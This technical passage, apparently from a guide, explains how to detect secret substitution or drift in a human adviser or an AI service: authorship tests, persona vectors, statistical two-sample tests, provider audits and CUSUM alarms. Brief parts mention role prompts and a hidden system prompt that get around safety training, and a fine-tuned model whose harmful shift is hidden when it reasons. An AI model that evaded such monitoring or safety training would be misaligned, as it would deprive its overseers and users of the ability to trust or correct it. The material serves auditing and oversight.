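For a model, the best compromise is usually to resend real past conversations at intervals as fixed prompts, with personal details removed. The set should include long conversations, since Tian's test raised false alarms when it compared late turns with answers from fresh conversations. A few prompts should stay unused until an alarm, in case the provider has learned to recognise the rest. The adviser's client has to rely mainly on ordinary traffic instead.

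### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | Access needed | Changes it can reveal | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Text | A new system prompt, a limit on output, a different model | Changes of content at the same length |
| Function words and phrasing | Text, preferably on similar topics | A different writer or model | A good stylistic copy; altered advice |
| Refusals | Replies to borderline requests | New safety training or instructions | Changes in quality or tone |
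| Task accuracy | Questions with known answers | A weaker model, damage from compression | Changes of manner |
| Patterns of tool use | Logs of the agent's actions | Less checking, different working habits | Changes in agents that only talk |
| Text embeddings | Text and an embedding program | A shift in topic or meaning | Small factual errors; some changes of style |
| Log probabilities | A service that returns them | Very small changes to the model or its software | Changes that leave the measured tokens alone |
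| Traits inside the model | The model's internal activity | Shifts in character, even if the answers look normal | Traits nobody chose to measure |

Function words are common words such as "the", "of" and "but", which carry grammar more than subject matter. Tool use means actions such as opening a file or running a search. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, have cited records of its tool use when complaining that it had changed.

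*SPASM* (2026), which simulates conversations between characters, asks each character a few fixed questions about its motives before the conversation and again during it. It converts each answer into a text embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and measures drift as the cosine distance between the old and new embeddings. This distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. An unchanged character's answers to the same question also vary somewhat, so the auditor has to measure how much they differ first.

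Access to log probabilities is uncommon. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of the 710 services that responded, or 23%, returned them.

### Authorship verification

Scholars and forensic linguists have long had to decide whether the same person wrote two sets of texts. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey of the field, calls this task verification and distinguishes it from attribution, which means picking an author from a list. The client's task is verification because she doesn't know who the substitute might be.

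Burrows's Delta, a classic measure of style, starts with the frequencies of many common words. From each word's frequency in a text, the analyst subtracts the word's average frequency across a collection of texts, then divides by the standard deviation so that the less frequent words count as much as the more frequent ones. Delta is the average absolute difference between two texts on this scale. A short message gives poor estimates of these frequencies, but pooling many messages can make up for this.

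Results from PAN, a series of public competitions, show how much the error rate depends on the material. Its scoring gives partial credit for leaving a hard case undecided. *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* (2017) lists 75.7% as the best score on the 2015 English problems. *O2D2* (2021) reports 92.8% for one team's system in 2020 and 95.0% for its successor in 2021. The tasks had also changed, so better methods explain only part of the rise. The 2023 competition required comparisons between different kinds of discourse, and one system that Wang cites had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

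Wang's survey gives other examples of the same failure. A program that identified authors by three-character sequences was right every time, but its accuracy fell to 44.6% when researchers swapped the subject areas of the training and test texts. Twelve verification methods all did little better than chance when topics didn't match. Even function words can vary with the topic, as four of ten common ones did in a study of two Greek newspaper writers. A style test therefore needs a baseline on the same topics as the new messages.

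### Intruders in command histories

Computer security has a closer parallel, because it involves a known user, a continuous record and an impostor who may arrive at any time. "Masquerade detection" means detecting someone who is using another person's account. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, recorded the names of 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. They chose 50 users as targets and kept each one's first 5,000 commands as a baseline. They divided the remaining commands into blocks of 100 and inserted blocks from the other 20 users, without telling the analysts where.

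Six methods then scored each block. The "uniqueness" method checked for commands that the user had never typed before and that few other people used. Others modelled which commands tend to follow which, or measured how well a compression program could shrink the new block when it was added to the end of the user's old commands.

| Method | False alarms | Missed intruder blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 1.4% | 60.6% |
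| IPAM (predicts the next command) | 2.7% | 58.9% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov (longer sequences) | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Sequence-match | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| Compression | 5.0% | 65.8% |
| Bayes one-step Markov (pairs of commands) | 6.7% | 30.7% |

Four of these methods had a target false-alarm rate of 1%, and none met it. Their thresholds were based on the first 5,000 commands, and people's work probably changed afterwards. Intruders accounted for 4.74% of the 5,000 test blocks, so the uniqueness method would have raised about 93 correct alarms and 67 false ones, and the Bayes method about 164 correct and 319 false.

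The intruders were ordinary users going about their own work, which made them harder to detect than someone behaving strangely. But unlike a trained substitute, they weren't trying to imitate the account's owner. Maxion and Townsend's *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines* later reported a 56% improvement in detection with a new classification algorithm.

Schonlau and colleagues also found that updating a baseline can damage it. Some methods added a new block of commands to the user's profile if it raised no alarm. This let in some intruders' commands. It also left out the genuine user's most unusual blocks, which made the profile so narrow that normal variation began to look like an intrusion. The compression and sequence-match methods worked better with a frozen baseline, while the uniqueness and multistep methods worked better with updates.

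### Character traits inside a model

All of these signals come from outside the agent, but someone who runs a language model can also measure its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes and writes text. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits such as sycophancy as directions in the space of possible activations.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the calculation. A researcher prompts the model to show the trait in one group of replies and to avoid it in another, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

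$$v = \bar a_{\text{with trait}} - \bar a_{\text{without trait}}$$

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses 20 questions and five versions of the instruction, which gives 100 replies per persona. A new reply's score is the inner product of its average activation with $v$. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, so that $v$ is (2, 0). A reply with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 = 5, and one with (1.2, 4) scores 2.4. The second activation has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

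Researchers can test whether such a direction matters by adding the vector to the activations while the model writes. In *PERSONA* (2026), this strengthened the corresponding trait, and subtracting the vector suppressed it. The exceptions were dependability, which was already near its maximum, and self-interest, which the model resisted because of its safety training. *The Assistant Axis* credits the original work with detecting character changes caused by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Kaplan describes a later monitor of this kind that distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly.

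*The Assistant Axis* applied the idea to a model's usual character as a whole. It had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, with five versions of the instructions for each role. For each model, it then subtracted the average activation across roles from the average when the model answered as itself. In all three models, the resulting direction was close to the main line along which the roles differed, with fantastical characters at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other.

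A model's position on this axis was moderately correlated with its harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, so distance alone doesn't determine harm. When the researchers kept the activations from moving too far from the assistant, harmful replies to prompts that used a role to get around safety training fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability on the tests they ran.

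The latest user message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, while the model's previous position mattered much less. An operator who uses the axis as a signal therefore has to compare readings taken on the same messages. Otherwise, a week of messages from distressed users could be mistaken for a change of model.

Only someone with access to the machine that runs the model can take these measurements, because an API returns text and at most some log probabilities. An auditor with a copy of an open model can measure the copy, but this doesn't establish what a service is running. For closed services, *Nautilus Compass* (2026) offers an alternative that uses only text, including reference examples that users can write themselves. *The Assistant Axis* tested no reasoning models and none of the most capable commercial models.

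### Sensitive signals and relevant ones

A signal can be sensitive to changes that don't matter to anyone. Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. They compared each original model with itself 1,000 times to measure the noise, then compared the originals with 290 altered versions. The average log probabilities reliably revealed the removal of about one in a thousand weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A test of 100 algebra questions detected the change only when one in 16 weights was removed, and a comparison of ordinary replies only when half were. The log-probability test also often detected a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, a change that a user would be very unlikely to notice.

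The method is also cheap. Hourly checks would cost an estimated 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. But it would miss the change if a provider shortened replies by making the model more likely to stop, because the first token would stay the same. It also doesn't show whether a change matters. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using it to trigger a closer investigation.

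Kaplan's experiments show the opposite problem, where a model's character changes without affecting its scores. In a preliminary run with tests of seven traits, the overall score stayed the same while two of the traits shifted. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. Its internal trait readings still shifted steadily, and its answers did too when reasoning was switched off.

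An operator who tested only with reasoning on could approve the model, then switch reasoning off to save money and expose users to changes the test missed. Operators can prevent this by testing both settings, reporting each trait separately, and deciding beforehand how large a change in each trait would matter to users.

### A baseline for the adviser

The client has about 720 messages from her adviser, sent over three years. She exports them with her own questions and the dates, and keeps the file outside the firm's app. She labels each message by topic and marks which messages belong to the same exchange. She then chooses a few signals to measure: whether the message ends with a question, its length, its most common function words, and whether the adviser declines to give an opinion. She chooses them before counting anything, because a habit chosen for looking steady in the record would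 seem steadier than it really is.

To find the noise floor for questions, she divides the record into 12 quarters of 60 messages. Suppose these numbers of messages end with a question:

| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 18 | 14 | 25 | 16 |
| Year 2 | 20 | 13 | 17 | 26 |
| Year 3 | 15 | 21 | 12 | 19 |

The total is 216 questions in 720 messages, or 30%, an average of 18 a quarter. If messages were independent, the variance between quarters would be 60 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 12.6. The actual variance is 19.8, or 1.57 times as much. The earlier rule, which raised the alarm at 25 questions in 62 messages, would have flagged the genuine adviser twice in three years. To keep the same error rates, the client needs about 62 × 1.57 = 97 new messages, nearly five months' worth. Twelve quarters give only a rough estimate of the factor of 1.57, and its true value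 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 4.5.

The client should also compare new messages only with old ones on the same topic. Suppose the adviser ends 20% of her messages about fees with a question and 40% of those about pensions, and the client has asked about each equally often. If the client now asks only about pensions, the rate rises from 30% to 40% with the same adviser, which is two-thirds of the way to the substitute's 45%. Comparing pension messages only with earlier pension messages avoids this problem, but it halves the baseline.

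She can use questions she already asks her adviser as fixed prompts. If she has asked every quarter for three years what she paid in fees and whether her pension is on course, she has 12 answers to each question and can keep asking without seeming odd. To test her signals on a known change of writer, she can borrow 60 messages that another adviser at the firm wrote to a friend, with the friend's permission, and check whether the signals distinguish them from her own adviser's messages in a typical quarter.

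The client leaves this baseline unchanged and stores new messages in a separate file. The adviser's habits will change over the years, so the baseline will eventually need newer material. When they next meet in person, the client can show the adviser some recent messages, ask whether she wrote them, and add the messages from that period to the baseline only if she did.

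## Testing whether two sets of outputs come from the same source

An auditor who compares a baseline with new outputs will almost always find some difference. A two-sample test assumes that both sets come from the same source (the null hypothesis) and rejects that assumption if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The earlier calculations for the adviser used a normal curve, which suits a count of questions but not a comparison of whole replies. Four recent tests for language models avoid this limitation. They differ in the access they need, what they cost, and how small a change they can detect.

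### Shuffling the labels

Suppose the client compares four old messages about fees with four new ones. The old ones have 38, 44, 52 and 58 words, an average of 48. The new ones have 50, 63, 70 and 77, an average of 65. If the same person wrote all eight in the same way, the labels "old" and "new" are unrelated to length, and every division of the eight lengths into two groups of four was equally likely.

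There are 70 such divisions. The averages differ by at least 17 words only when one group is 38, 44, 50 and 52, or 38, 44, 50 and 58, or 38, 44, 52 and 58. Each of these can be either the old group or the new one, which makes six divisions. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true, is therefore 6/70, or 8.6%. A client who had decided to reject the null hypothesis only if the p-value was below 5% would have to read more outputs.

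This is a permutation test. It works with any measure of difference and does not require the data to follow a particular distribution, but it needs enough data. With three messages on each side, there are only 20 ways to divide them, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 10%, however different the messages are. Large samples have too many divisions to list, so a computer shuffles the labels at random, perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

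The messages also have to be interchangeable under the null hypothesis. If the adviser tends to ask several questions in the same exchange, the client should shuffle whole exchanges. If the client has started to ask more about pensions, she should shuffle only within each topic. She can also compare the answers to a fee question she has asked every quarter for three years. If the 13th answer is longer than the 12 before it, the p-value for an increase in length is 1/13, or 7.7%. If the 13th and 14th are both longer than all 12, it is 1/91, or 1.1%. Two quarters of answers could be enough, provided she chose length as the measure beforehand.

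Shuffling keeps the false-alarm rate under control whatever the measure of difference, but the power depends on choosing a good one.

### Comparing whole replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, needed a measure that works for any text. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar replies are within each set and between the two sets. If $y$ and $y'$ are independent replies from the original model, $z$ and $z'$ are independent replies from the service, and $k$ measures the similarity of two replies to the same prompt, then

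$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. (Many texts call the square root of this quantity the MMD.) If both sets have the same source, a reply resembles the other set as much as its own, and the terms cancel.

The measure of similarity, called a kernel, can be simple. Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose the original model gives three replies to a question about a falling market, "sell the shares", "sell your shares" and "keep your shares", and the service gives "keep some cash", "keep your cash" and "hold some cash". Two of the original's replies match in 5/9 of their positions on average, and so do two of the service's. One of the original's replies and one of the service's match in 4/27 on average. The estimated MMD is 5/9 + 5/9 − 2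 × 4/27, or 0.81. Six replies are too few for a permutation test, because there are only ten ways to split them into two groups of three, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/10.

A stricter kernel would count only identical replies as matches, but long replies are seldom identical, so it would usually find no matches in a small sample. With the position kernel, the MMD compares how often each token appears at each position but ignores which tokens appear together. Suppose one model answers "keep cash" half the time and "sell shares" half the time, while another splits its answers evenly between "keep shares" and "sell cash". Their advice is opposite, but the MMD is zero because both models use each word equally often at each position.

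In simulations, Gao and colleagues compared original models with altered versions by asking them to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, with up to 50 tokens per reply. Some altered models were quantized, storing their weights with fewer digits to save memory. Others carried a watermark, a slight bias in the choice of tokens that lets a program recognise the text later. With ten replies to each prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power was 77.4%. Its power was much lower against a mild reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text.

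They then audited 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. The companies said each service ran one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Many people run such models with 16-bit numbers, so the researchers flagged a service only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, repeated each test on ten samples, and counted a service as failing if at least half of the repeats rejected the null hypothesis.

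Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's. Chance alone would rarely produce even one failure at these settings. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and its replies varied less than they should have. Auditing a service on one set of prompts cost at most 93 cents.

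The audit could not show what the companies had done. Only two had disclosed changes that could alter the replies. One of them, Together AI, had disclosed quantization but passed every test, either because the change was too mild to detect or because it did not affect these models. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI. He and his colleagues say they did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

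### Ranking a reply among those of a local copy

An auditor who can run a local copy of the advertised model gets a probability for every token as well as the text. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sent each of 100 prompts once to the service and 100 times to a local copy. They took the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, so that a provider would find it hard to distinguish the test from ordinary use.

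The test scores each reply by how low its tokens rank in the local copy's predictions. If a reply's four tokens rank first, first, third and second, its score is the average of the natural logarithms of 1, 1, 3 and 2, or 0.45. A reply whose tokens all rank first scores 0. The auditor then calculates the share of the copy's 100 replies that score lower than the service's reply, breaking ties at random.

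If the service runs the same model, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the shares from many prompts should be spread evenly. Tian's test, described earlier, ranked a suspect reply among only four genuine ones, so a single reply could never be strong evidence. This test uses 100 reference replies, which gives finer ranks, and combines the ranks across prompts.

To measure unevenness, the auditor sorts the $n$ shares from lowest to highest and calls them $s_1$ to $s_n$. If they were perfectly even, the share in position $i$ would be $e_i = (i - 0.5)/n$. The Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up the squared gaps and a small constant:

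$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Suppose the auditor uses only five prompts and gets shares of 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Evenly spaced shares would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The squared gaps add up to 0.495, and adding the constant, 0.017, gives a statistic of 0.51. The cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate is roughly 0.45, so the auditor would reject the null hypothesis. The service's replies contain too many tokens to which the genuine model assigns low probability.

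Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD test, giving each 100 replies from the service. They simulated a provider that sent some share of the requests to a substitute, then averaged each test's power over shares from 0% to 100%.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
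| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B with a hidden prompt that bypasses its safety training | 0.89 to 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.80 |

Neither test was much use for detecting 8-bit versions. For Gemma and Mistral, both tests detected the change less than 10% of the time on average, little better than a 5% false-alarm rate. A hidden system prompt was much easier to detect, although the model's weights had not changed. This is useful for auditors concerned with safety, because such a prompt can affect users far more than mild quantization does.

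The two tests mostly agreed on commercial services, and both found clear differences in Llama 3.2 3B as served by two companies. They disagreed about Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, where the MMD test rejected the null hypothesis every time and the rank test rejected it 19% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that the service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position in the MMD test's comparison. When they put the space back, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

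The main drawback of the rank test is that it requires the real model's weights. Customers can't run a local copy of Claude or GPT, so they can't use the test on those models, and it can't be used on a human adviser either. Even for an open model, the auditor needs hardware that can produce 10,000 short replies for each test.

### Averaging the log probabilities of one token

If the service returns log probabilities, the auditor doesn't need a local copy of the model or long replies. Log probability tracking, the one-letter test by Chauvin and colleagues described earlier, uses only the first token of each reply.

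Services usually list only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, and the list can vary from request to request. If a token is missing from one list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list, since its real value can't be higher. It then averages each token's log probability over the baseline requests and over the new ones. For $n$ tokens with averages $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$, the statistic is

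$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose three tokens average −0.10, −2.60 and −4.00 in the baseline and −0.13, −2.45 and −3.88 in the new sample. The differences are 0.03, 0.15 and 0.12, so $S$ is 0.10. Whether that is large depends on how much the numbers vary when nothing has changed. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the requests between the two samples and recalculating $S$ each time.

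An auditor who sees only the chosen tokens has far less information than one who sees log probabilities. In the example, the probability of the most likely token falls from about 90.5% to 87.8%. Detecting this by counting how often the token appears would take roughly 800 replies, at a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, even if the auditor knew the original probability exactly. An auditor who reads the log probabilities may need only ten replies, because they show the shift directly, with noise only from rounding and server load.

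The choice of prompt hardly matters. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest did only about 1% better than the letter "x". Restrictions on access matter more. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through the gateway OpenRouter, which raises the price of a one-token test. The researchers still used the method to monitor 189 services hourly for more than four months, which would have been much more expensive with the other tests.

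### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

Most services do not return log probabilities, but an auditor can still run a very sensitive test on text alone by choosing the right prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

The temperature formula shows why they work. If only two tokens are in play and the score of one exceeds the other's by $d$, the model picks the first with probability

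$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

With an exact tie, $d$ is 0 and the model picks each token half the time at any temperature above zero. If a small change to the model raises $d$ by 0.02, $p$ moves only from 50% to 50.5% at temperature 1. The formula divides $d$ by the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.01 the same change has the effect of a gap of 2 at temperature 1, and $p$ rises to 88%. The table gives the number of replies needed to detect the change with 5% false alarms and 80% power. The last column covers the case where one token was already ahead by 2.

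| Temperature | Favoured token's share after a tie breaks | Replies needed from a tie | Replies needed from a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 62,000 | 149,000 |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 621 | Tens of billions |
| 0.01 | 88.1% | 9 | Out of reach |

Lowering the temperature makes a tied prompt extremely sensitive and an ordinary prompt useless. For a small change $\delta$ in the gap, the strength of the evidence in one reply is about $p(1-p)\,\delta^2/T^2$. With a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter, so the evidence grows without limit as the temperature falls. Otherwise, the model almost always picks the favourite at low temperatures, and the evidence vanishes because $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $1/T^2$ grows.

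Computers round the scores, and server load shifts them slightly, so many prompts behave as if tied even though exact ties should almost never occur in theory. The two versions of Richard Feynman's birthplace that the model gave at temperature 0 came from a near-tie of this kind, though it occurred 102 tokens into the reply.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The auditor then sends each of these 50 times to build a baseline. When new replies are collected later, the simplest test rejects the null hypothesis if a token appears in one sample but not the other. This test requires more than a few new replies, because an unchanged model choosing between two equally likely tokens gives the same one three times in a row 25% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues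 wanted only three new replies per prompt, so they used five prompts, measured the total variation distance between old and new replies for each, and averaged the five distances. With equally likely tokens, an unchanged model would give three identical replies to every one of the five prompts only about once in a thousand tests.

A search of 131 commercial services, covering 78 models from 34 providers, found at least one border input on 78% of the services. The search excluded the more expensive services, so this share may not hold for the largest models. The method failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, because the auditor never sees the first token. Border inputs found on one company's copy of a model were more likely than other prompts to work on another company's copy, but they hardly carried over to different models.

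In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public list of changes confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two other changes, both in DeepSeek-V3 on other companies' services, happened around the time Together AI replaced the same model. The other five remain unexplained. The trial shows that the method can detect a real replacement on a live service, but the researchers had no complete record of what had changed, so they could not count false alarms or missed changes.

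### How the tests compare on small changes

To compare tests fairly, an auditor needs models with changes of known size. Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark for this purpose. It starts with five open models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights and makes 58 altered versions of each, 290 in all. Some versions were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others had random noise added to their weights, or had between a thousandth and all of their weights removed.

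The researchers measured each test by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots power against the false-alarm rate. This is the same quantity as the AUROC in the dispute over AI text. Here it is the probability that comparing the original with an altered version gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Each comparison used ten replies per prompt from each side.

| Test | Prompts and reply length | Average AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
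|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 1 prompt, 1 token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 prompts, 5 tokens | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, 50 tokens | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs use GPT-4.1's prices and assume one reply to each prompt every hour, so collecting enough new replies for a comparison of this size would take ten hours. Log probability tracking costs far less than the algebra questions, but its advantage in accuracy is uncertain because their intervals overlap.

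All the tests had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. In one of the five models, one step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The later study of border inputs expanded the benchmark to nine models and included even smaller changes. Border inputs reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At the same cost, a version of the MMD test at temperature 0 reached only 0.61, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. Border inputs also reached an AUC of 0.87 on models with a single step of fine-tuning, using text alone.

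These results deserve some caution because the team that built TinyChange also invented the two tests that did best on it. The team didn't include the rank test, so the results don't show where that test would place. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee much power at a strict false-alarm rate. If the statistic followed a bell curve of the same width before and after a change, an AUC of 0.915 would mean 62% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 35% at a 1% rate.

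### Why a weak test can catch a full swap

The AUC of 0.670 is an average over changes that range from obvious to almost imperceptible, so a test can have this seemingly poor score and still detect some changes reliably. For example, a test that separated a third of the altered versions perfectly and did no better than guessing on the rest would average 0.67. That might be enough for a customer who only wants to know whether a provider has replaced the advertised model with a cheaper one.

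In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the MMD test compared 13 models using ten replies to each of 25 prompts. It detected the difference between two models 100% of the time unless both were Llama models. It detected a swap of Llama-3.1 70B for the much smaller 8B version 75% of the time. Models from the same family tended to write more alike than models of the same size from different families, which suggests that training data shapes a model's replies more than size does.

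Replacing the whole model is easier to detect than fine-tuning it slightly, because a larger difference shows up in far fewer replies. Ten replies per prompt may be far too few to detect one step of fine-tuning but plenty to detect a different model. A highly sensitive test may even be a nuisance when checking for a full replacement, because it also reacts to hardware and software changes that the customer doesn't care about.

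### Choosing a test

| Test | Access needed | Replies for one test | Rejects the null hypothesis when |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Text from both sources | About 10 per prompt from each, for 20 to 25 prompts | The two sets match each other much less than they match themselves |
| Rank | Text from the service and a local copy of the model | 1 from the service and 100 from the copy, for 100 prompts | The ranks are unevenly spread |
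| Log probability | Log probabilities from the service | About 10 single tokens before and after | The average log probabilities differ by more than shuffling explains |
| Border input | Text at a very low temperature | 50 before and 3 after, for 5 prompts | The mix of first tokens has shifted or collapsed to one |

An auditor checking whether a service runs a particular open model needs a trusted copy for comparison, so the rank test or the MMD test is the natural choice. The rank test is better at detecting partial substitution and needs only one reply per prompt, while the MMD test doesn't require token probabilities from the copy. If the provider cooperates, stricter checks are possible. For example, *DiFR* (2025) compares individual tokens with those a trusted copy produces from the same random seed, the number that determines the random draws.

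For a closed model, the auditor usually can't obtain a trusted copy and can only compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Log probability tracking is the cheapest option if the service returns log probabilities, and border inputs are the best substitute if it doesn't. Neither method can show that the model was genuine when the baseline began. Both examine only the start of a reply to an artificial prompt, so an auditor worried about advice, tone or safety should add a test on realistic conversations.

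*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compares text embeddings of replies and adds up the evidence as replies arrive. Using embeddings should make the result less sensitive to a stray space. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes another low-cost test, designed for checking resellers.

A client who writes to a human adviser can't use any of the three tests that repeat prompts, because she can't ask the same question ten times in a morning. The rank test uses each question only once, but it requires a copy of the adviser. Her remaining option is a permutation test on the habits she recorded or on the answers to her quarterly questions. It would detect a crude substitute but probably not a careful one.

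### What a rejection leaves open

A p-value of 1% means that an unchanged agent would produce a difference at least this large only 1% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that someone replaced the agent, because if replacements are rare, most rejections may still be false alarms. A test that fails to reject may have had too few replies to detect a replacement.

Even a correct rejection doesn't identify what caused the difference. Chauvin and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a change of model from a change in the machines running it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same model could produce a large MMD when run with different software, even at a reputable provider. The missing space on Hugging Face's service was a real difference between two sets of outputs, but a change of model didn't cause it.

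The size of the difference also doesn't show whether the replies have become worse, since fixing a bug could produce as large an MMD as the bug itself. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of services or models with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The MMD explained only 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. For example, two versions of Llama-3.1 8B both solved fewer than 10% of the problems but had very different outputs. Perplexity's version wrote incorrect code, while a 4-bit version wrote nonsense such as strings of exclamation marks.

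To learn what changed, the auditor has to read the replies, and may see a pattern that isn't there. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) guards against this by splitting the prompts into two parts. A language model reads about 20 pairs of replies from one part and describes how the two sources seem to differ. A blind test on the other part then checks whether the description distinguishes the sources, with a correction for the number of descriptions tested. The adviser's client could do the same by hand, looking for odd habits in half of the new messages and counting them only in the other half.

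## Monitoring a running service and setting the alarm

An auditor who runs a two-sample test every hour at a 5% false-alarm rate will get about 438 false alarms a year from a service that never changes. A year has 8,760 hours, and one test in 20 rejects the null hypothesis by chance. The adviser's client has the same problem. If she applies her 62-message test to each new block of 62 messages, she will wrongly accuse the firm about once every five years.

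The auditor could lower the threshold for rejecting the null hypothesis to a p-value of 1 in 8,760, which would cut false alarms to about one a year. But each test would still use only one hour's replies, so the auditor might never notice a small change that takes several days of evidence to detect.

Repeatedly testing all the replies collected so far doesn't work either. With a normal-curve test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% after two equal batches and 19% after ten, and it approaches certainty as testing continues. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) repeatedly applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard two-sample test, to unchanged language models. The test raised a false alarm in four of 72 runs, compared with one for a method designed for repeated use. That difference is too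 small to prove much, so the calculated probabilities are a stronger argument against repeated testing.

Old evidence also makes new changes slower to detect. Suppose the client keeps a running total of log-likelihood ratios, as in Wald's test, but never stops. After two years of genuine messages, the total will have fallen to about −23. If a substitute then takes over, the total will take some 450 messages, or almost two more years, just to return to zero.

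### The CUSUM procedure

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a simple remedy, which is to stop the total from falling below zero. His procedure is known as CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". For the question habit, it has four steps:

1. The client starts with a total of 0.
2. She adds 0.405 for each message that ends with a question and subtracts 0.241 for each message that doesn't. These are the log-likelihood ratios for an adviser who ends 30% of messages with a question and a substitute who ends 45% that way.
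3. If the result is negative, she sets the total back to 0.
4. She raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, $b$.

In symbols, if $x_n$ is the latest message, the new total is

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ln\frac{Q(x_n)}{P(x_n)}\right)$$

Seven messages might go as follows:

| Message | Ends with a question? | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 2 | No | −0.241 | 0.164 |
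| 3 | No | −0.241 | 0 (instead of −0.077) |
| 4 | Yes | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 5 | Yes | +0.405 | 0.810 |
| 6 | Yes | +0.405 | 1.215 |
| 7 | No | −0.241 | 0.974 |

While the adviser is writing, the average message lowers the total by 0.047, so the total keeps returning to zero. Once the substitute takes over, the average message raises it by 0.050, and it starts to climb.

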